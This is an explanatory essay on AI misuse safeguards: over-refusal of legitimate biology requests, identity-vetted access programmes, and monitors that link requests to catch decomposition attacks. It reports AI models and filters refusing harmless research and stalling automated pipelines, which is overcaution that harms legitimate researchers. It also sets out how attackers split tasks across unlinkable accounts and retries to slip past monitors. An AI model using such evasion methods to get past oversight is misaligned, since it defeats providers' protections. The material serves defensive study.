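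Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many requests about human proteins as Opus 4.6. Of the 47 human-protein requests, 21 changed from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none changed the other way. Opus 4.6 had already refused everything in the last two columns, so the stricter safeguards couldn't increase refusals there, though they may have helped in ways this test doesn't cover.

Even when the protein was harmless, refusal rates depended on the kind of work requested. The four Anthropic models refused 10% of requests to predict a human protein's structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Nearly all their refusals came with the same stated reason, so Weidener and colleagues suspected that a filter around the models was refusing the requests, rather than the models themselves.

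Grok and Gemini refused nearly all the openly harmful requests but very few of those about human proteins. This helps honest researchers but offers little protection against a decomposition attack, whose individual requests don't state a harmful purpose.

It isn't obvious that a model should refuse the requests in the third column either. They keep a legitimate research context, and a protein that binds tightly to a toxin could be the start of a treatment. The paper scores models by the refusal rate in the third column minus the rate in the first, so a model can score higher by refusing researchers with legitimate reasons to ask.

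The chance of hitting a refusal also grows with each step of a legitimate project, just as it does in an attack. Weidener and colleagues note that a refusal at any step can stop an automated research pipeline. If each of ten steps has a 4% chance of refusal, about a third of such projects will stop before the end.

In 2025, Anthropic wanted to stop only the most serious misuse, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, but it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier flags a query, a less capable model answers instead. AI researchers objected as soon as they learned of this rerouting, which also covered chemistry and cybersecurity, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* adds that harmless requests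 stopped some sessions in the middle of a task.

An update in August cut these biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research questions, so most of the earlier fallbacks must have been for questions the company now considers safe enough to answer. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

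Anthropic defends the overblocking by saying that its tests found Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. If the tests are right, temporary overblocking seems reasonable. But the same argument could justify blocking almost any scientific question, which was Pozen's criticism of the mosaic theory.

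Some refusals clearly protect nothing, because the same information is available from other models. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe asking how a soap-like substance breaks open human cells in patients' samples, a step used when looking for microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who had written the question, gave the best open-weight answers 85% and the Opus 5 answer 75%. One of the 85% answers cost five cents, and anyone with bad intentions could have got it for the same price. This was a single question with a single grader, so it is little evidence of how often such refusals happen or which model is better.

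The evidence for security work is less direct. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme meant to "reduce friction for defenders", which implies that the ordinary safeguards hinder them.

### Deciding by who asks

Under that programme, the provider checks the person or organisation instead of trying to infer a purpose from the request, and relaxes some safeguards for those it approves. Anthropic did this on a small scale in 2025, when it let some users work without its output classifiers after staff had examined their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with Anthropic's policies and their information security. OpenAI and Anthropic now run larger programmes for both security and biology.

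| Programme | Who can get access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | individuals who verify their identity, and companies on behalf of their teams | fewer obstacles to defensive work, with higher tiers for those who prove more |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | vetted developers and US government partners | GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | security teams | advanced cybersecurity capabilities on several Claude models |
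| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | life science professionals | Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* explains the tiers in OpenAI's security programme, and OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces its biology programme. Anthropic offers its most capable model for these fields only to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI forbids even approved users to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation.

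The main argument for vetting is that it uses information that no request contains to restore access for people whose work the filters block. The one-attempt result gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose approved users send 80% of the harmless requests that overlap with the 91 tasks, spread evenly over the functions, and no attacker gets approval. The provider can then answer all requests from approved users and block only some of the rest. Full protection would require blocking 3.5% of matched requests instead of 17.5%.

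Everyone without approval still has 17.5% of their overlapping requests blocked. They may end up worse off than before, because a provider that gets fewer complaints from large customers has less reason to make its filters more precise.

The calculation also depends on vetting to keep attackers out, but checking someone's job can't establish their intent. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. A life sciences programme is designed to admit scientists. An attacker could also steal an approved account, which is presumably why Anthropic looked at applicants' information security. Providers therefore still need to monitor approved users, particularly because an attacker who gets through will face weaker filters.

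### Who vetting leaves out

How many people a programme excludes depends on what it checks. A student can usually prove their identity but can't show that they are a legitimate organisation. A laboratory of three people may do careful work but have no documented security practices. Large institutions can pass checks like Anthropic's in 2025 more easily, and OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* names US Bank and the security company Zscaler among its programme's participants. OpenAI says there that the programme should reflect the breadth of the people doing this work, which is more likely with its route for individuals than if it were open only to organisations.

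Another objection is cost. *Mythos the rise of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that advanced help with biology shouldn't go only to companies that can pay for it, because others could use it to work on rare diseases. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their ordinary services cheaper for scientists. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, and OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers free access to up to 200,000 researchers worldwide. This should help in poorer countries, where a subscription can be a large expense. But a free subscription doesn't by itself relax any safeguards, so a virologist in Kampala with a free account could still get no answer to a virology question.

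Access can also depend on a person's nationality rather than their work. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, but said this process shouldn't become the long-term default. The government has since lifted the controls on Mythos 5.

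Vetting is easiest to justify where a guarded model offers dangerous help that people can't get elsewhere. The realistic alternative to vetting may then be that no outside researcher gets access, as nearly happened with biology on Fable 5. Vetting is hard to justify for questions like the one about human cells, which open-weight models answer well for anyone. Figures on how many applicants each programme accepts, by country and type of institution, would help show how serious the exclusion is.

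A provider can also reduce the exclusion by granting narrower permissions. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* lists scoped authorisation and privacy-preserving credentials among the possible remedies. For example, a university could vouch for a student's project without naming the student, and the provider could unlock only the functions the project needs. An attacker with that credential would still have to get the other pieces elsewhere.

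## Monitoring users and traffic instead of single prompts

A monitor can judge a request together with earlier ones, which researchers call stateful monitoring. If the company combined the employee's questions about travel, lawyers and accounting rules, a monitor could work out that they narrow four firms down to Birch. The hard part is deciding whose questions to combine. A monitor can cover one conversation, one account or all of a provider's traffic. Wider coverage catches more attacks that are spread across conversations or accounts, but it also combines more unrelated questions.

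### One conversation

The narrowest monitors store the conversation and reassess it at each turn. *TRACE* (2026) describes one that picks out clues from the history, scores two competing explanations of what the user wants, and chooses how to respond. *THRD* (2026) also checks the answers already given and uses the result at the next turn. TurnGate, which *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) summarises, also reads the answer the model is about to give and blocks at the earliest turn that would enable harm.

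Monitoring conversations one at a time can work well when the whole attack is in a single conversation. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, had a language model check AI agents' conversations individually while the agents worked on hard cybersecurity puzzles. With a moderate rate of false alarms, the monitor caught nearly every attack contained in a single conversation, but only about 20% of those divided among several accounts. An open-weight model solved none of the puzzles alone, but in divided attacks it solved 37% to 40% of them by directing GPT-5.2 agents that each had only a small part of the task.

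The employee starts a new conversation for each question, so a monitor of this kind would judge every question with an empty history.

### One account

The covert-misuse benchmark by Brown and colleagues includes a monitor that links all of a user's requests across conversations. The team first gave a model each user's most recent requests, but older ones dropped out because a model can read only a limited number at once. They then built a buffer that keeps the most suspicious requests, however old they are.

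A guard classifier scores each request as it arrives, and a buffer keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to 30. A judge model reads these together and labels the user harmful or benign. A user labelled harmful gets no more answers. The tests used histories of 10 to 400 requests.

The buffer's benefit depended on the judge. With an 8-billion-parameter guard classifier as judge, adding the buffer raised the area under the curve only from 0.76 to 0.79. With a general 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but better at finding a pattern across several.

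False alarms are still a serious problem. When the monitor was strict enough to catch 90% of attacks, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. The paper lists the remaining 81% to 87% as a false-positive rate, but this is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of innocent users who were flagged. Judging single prompts was far worse. Only 16% of flags were correct when one request in ten belonged to an attack, and 1.5% when one in a hundred did, which is hardly better than flagging everything. Brown and colleagues also report that false alarms rose for every classifier they tried as attack requests became a smaller part of a user's traffic.

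The buffer depends on attack requests looking at least slightly more suspicious than the user's other requests, and the question about Oslo may not meet that condition. If the employee uses the assistant all day, thirty questions that look more suspicious could easily push it out of the buffer.

The detectors in *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) use a graph that connects the actions an AI agent took with its tools across a user's sessions. To test them, the researchers recreated parts of 24 cyber campaigns from public reports, including the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Reports directly confirm that the attackers used language models in 13 of the 24. A language model split each campaign into 4 to 16 pieces, and the researchers kept only sets of pieces that a single-prompt judge accepted and that worked in a closed test environment.

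The seven detectors reached an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.96. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flags that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of harmful events found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall would score 0.90. These scores may be too optimistic, because a language model invented the innocent sessions. In an early version, these sessions were so short that detectors could very easily tell them from attacks. Mehta and colleagues then matched the two kinds of session on length and several other features, but left a full check for remaining differences to later work. Three simple machine-learning methods also did well, which could mean some differences remain. The detectors also examine records of completed actions, so they can identify an attacker but not stop that attack.

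Both approaches work only if the provider can link a person's sessions. An attacker can open several accounts to prevent this, though Brown and colleagues point out that doing so takes effort, may require separate payment details, and can itself look unusual.

### All traffic

A monitor that compares requests from every account can work without identifying the senders, but it needs another way to link requests. The monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues links them by similarity. It gives each new request a suspicion score and converts the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then adds the conversation to the nearest cluster of earlier ones or starts a new cluster. When a cluster contains enough suspicious entries, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether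 to refuse the request. Comparing each request with clusters instead of every past conversation keeps the delay negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Pieces of one task may have little in common on the surface. Someone building a robot might ask about batteries, motors and sensors, and a measure of ordinary similarity would put these questions in different clusters. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, therefore trained a small model to group requests by their underlying aim. Their dataset has 3.62 million requests, including pieces of about 8,600 harmful aims, and they trained on roughly four fifths of it. Training pulls pieces of the same harmful aim together and pushes harmless requests away from them, but it doesn't pull harmless requests towards each other. Only harmful requests should then form tight groups, so closeness to an earlier request becomes a warning sign. If *z*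 is the new request's vector and *z*ⱼ is the vector of an earlier request, TwinGate blocks the new request when

max *z* · *z*ⱼ > *τ*,

where the maximum is over all stored requests and *τ* is a fixed threshold. Before this step, a separate model checks whether the request nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate copies the earlier decision, so that a popular harmless question doesn't trigger the alarm.

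The retriever in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, IntentAlign-MiniLM, also learns to match aims, but a language model makes the decision. The retriever finds the past queries most likely to belong to the same task as the new one, and the language model judges them all together. An 8-billion-parameter judge recognised 49.5% of the pieces of harmful tasks when given one past query and 76.5% when given five.

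| System | How it links requests | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering monitor | similar text, from any account | 65.8% of attacks | 1.47% of innocent conversations |
| TwinGate | similar aim, with no account data | over 76% of harmful aims | under 0.2% of innocent requests |
| IntentAlign-MiniLM with judge | similar aim, in a store of past queries | 76.5% of harmful pieces | 8.8% of flagged pieces |

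These figures can't be used to rank the systems because they count different things. TwinGate's figure counts an aim as caught if the system blocks any one piece. In a test with one set of pieces per aim, TwinGate first blocked a piece at position 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

The results also depend on how much of the traffic is innocent. The clustering monitor's figures come from tests with 100 innocent conversations per attack conversation, where an ordinary monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55%. With ten innocent conversations per attack, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87%, at a false-alarm rate of 2.4% to 3.1%. Its advantage narrowed as innocent traffic grew, and real services have far more innocent traffic. Even TwinGate's false-alarm rate of 0.2% would mean up to 200,000 wrongly blocked requests a day on a service that receives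 100 million.

IntentAlign-MiniLM's top result came from the right task 95.7% of the time when it searched a store of 50,000 real user queries. This fell to 77.2% after the researchers added five similar-looking queries with different aims for each test query. In the hardest version of this test, the five retrievers they compared found the right task for 88% to 96% of harmless queries but only 51% to 62% of harmful ones. The judge's 8.8% error rate comes from a separate test in which the store contained only pieces of split tasks, so it may not apply to ordinary traffic.

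None of these systems can detect whether the same person receives the answers. If three colleagues separately asked about the director's travel, the lawyers and the accounting rules, TwinGate would treat them the same way it treats the employee.

### When the same traffic has two explanations

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proves that better traffic analysis can't solve this problem. Suppose the three questions come from three accounts that the company can't link. The accounts may belong to three colleagues who need the answers for their work and never compare them, or to one person who collects all three answers. The questions, accounts and timing are identical in both cases, so any monitor will make the same decisions, even though someone learns about Birch only in the second case. Risk scores, vectors and draft answers don't help, because the monitor computes them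 from the same traffic.

Such a monitor may still be useful if honest users are easy to recognise. For example, the finance secretary may ask about the director's travel every week from the same account. The company could keep answering the secretary but refuse the first such question from an unfamiliar account. This would stop attackers who use new accounts and get only one attempt, and the company would refuse few honest colleagues unless they also use unfamiliar accounts.

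The researchers tested both extremes on their 91 programming tasks and the matched harmless requests, which ask for the same functions as the attacks. Stopping every one-attempt attack meant refusing about 0.8% of the matched requests when honest users were recognisable, and 17.5% when every honest user looked new. The second figure is the same rate as in the one-attempt result for blocking requests. With random groupings between these extremes and a limit of 1%, the typical attack success rate was 80%, and most groupings gave between 36% and 91%.

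Retries weaken even the favourable case. Let *d* be the share of matched requests the provider must refuse to stop every one-attempt attack, *β* the share it is willing to refuse, and *R* the number of attempts allowed for each piece. The lowest attack success rate it can guarantee is

1 − *β* / (*d*(*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*)),

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula to a 1% limit.

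| Attempts per piece | Honest users recognisable | Honest users all new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 94% |
| 2 | 37% | 97% |
| 5 | 75% | 99% |
| 16 | 92% | 99.6% |

The formula assumes that honest users also try again after being refused. To keep an attacker out for 16 attempts, the provider has to refuse some honest users 16 times, which quickly uses up the limit.

This result assumes that the provider counts every refusal. If it instead counts an honest user once, and only if that user never gets an answer, the formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. A provider willing to refuse the same few people repeatedly could therefore keep more protection than the table shows.

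With each retry, the attacker also learns something about what the monitor allows. In a simulation, an attacker that learned only whether each request had passed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never adapted. The provider learns much less from the same decisions, since a block doesn't show whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

### Ten policies under a 1% limit

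The same researchers tested ten policies on these tasks, including no defence and adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor. A policy was allowed to wrongly block at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. With one attempt per piece, the best policy within these limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. TwinGate and the clustering monitor stopped no attacks at the settings needed to stay within the limits. On kinds of task new to the policies, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt and all of them after two.

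One policy had the unrealistic advantage of an exact record of which function each request would provide. When it combined everyone's requests, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of matched requests. When it tracked each account separately, it refused nobody, but attackers who used new accounts always succeeded. The policy lacked information about who would receive and combine the answers. A hypothetical monitor that also had this information would stop every attack without refusing any honest user.

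The test was able to detect a successful defence. In a more favourable setting, one policy reduced attack success to 9% and another to zero within the limit on matched requests, but a single retry raised both rates to about 99%.

These results seem to conflict with the much better ones in the TwinGate and clustering monitor papers, probably mainly because the innocent traffic differed. The earlier tests didn't require innocent users to ask for the same functions as the attackers, which made attacks easier to recognise. Bowen Sun led both the TwinGate paper and the later one, so the less favourable result doesn't come from a rival team.

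The adaptation may also have put the clustering monitor at a disadvantage, since it normally uses an agent's actions as well as its requests. No public data shows which accounts share answers, so the researchers had to choose the groupings. The experiment shows what happens when attackers can't be linked and honest users want the same things, but not how often both conditions hold on a real service.

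### What the remedies cost

The researchers conclude that a provider needs either information from outside the traffic or some control over what users can combine. Reliable identity checks are the most direct source of that information. If each person had one lasting account, a monitor could put the employee's three questions together and leave the secretary alone. Brown and colleagues suggest that the rules requiring banks to identify their customers could eventually help. But identity checks exclude people without the right documents, and may deter people who want to ask about an illness or a violent partner without giving their name. Trusted access programmes have the same problem on a smaller scale.

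Making new accounts expensive would limit retries without requiring users to identify themselves. Suppose a new account costs $20, and an attacker splits a task into three pieces and tries each piece five times, using a new account for every attempt. The attack could cost up to $300. That might deter a curious student but not a state-backed group, and a fee high enough to deter the group would exclude most honest users.

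A provider can also control how people use the answers. The company assistant could arrange a meeting with the finance director without saying where the director is. A provider could run a program for a user in a closed environment instead of handing over the code. This works for some tasks, but honest users can't take the result elsewhere, and they have to trust the provider with more of their work.

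Monitoring requires storing users' private conversations. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists consent, retention, access and auditing among the unsolved problems, and warns that a judge could combine an honest user's unrelated questions into what looks like a harmful plan. When the stored history covers many users, one person's questions can also lead the system to refuse another person's request, as with query auditing on a shared record.

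Storing less history protects privacy but leaves more attacks undetected. TwinGate can hold about six million requests on one 40-gigabyte graphics processor. A service with 100 million requests a day would fill that space in about an hour and a half, though it could add more processors. Sun and colleagues found that by merging similar entries, the system could keep most of its accuracy with a store one quarter the size of the traffic, but accuracy fell sharply when the store was one tenth the size.

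### What laboratories do, and what they can't see

Laboratories look beyond single conversations. OpenAI's 2026 description of its safeguards for Astra includes offline detection, and Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes people who split weapons work across sessions, which investigators would have struggled to notice by reading one session at a time. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write that Anthropic identified the 2025 espionage campaign by piecing together evidence from separate agent sessions. Anthropic banned accounts as a result, but Brown and colleagues note that it didn't specify how the attackers had distributed their activity across identities.

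In 2024, Anthropic researchers described Clio, a system that groups millions of conversation snippets and can reveal coordinated abuse. According to Brown and colleagues, its developers published no measurements of how well it detects such abuse. Offline investigation can use slower, more careful methods than a live monitor, and a mistaken suspicion needn't interrupt anyone's work. But by the time investigators act, the attacker may already have the answers.

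A provider's records also cover only part of an attack that uses several providers. The employee might learn about the lawyers' speciality from the law firm's assistant, which the takeover company doesn't run. To catch this, the two firms would have to share what people ask their assistants, and AI companies would similarly have to share users' prompts with competitors. Sharing only the details of confirmed attackers would expose fewer honest users, but it would help only after someone had caught the attacker.
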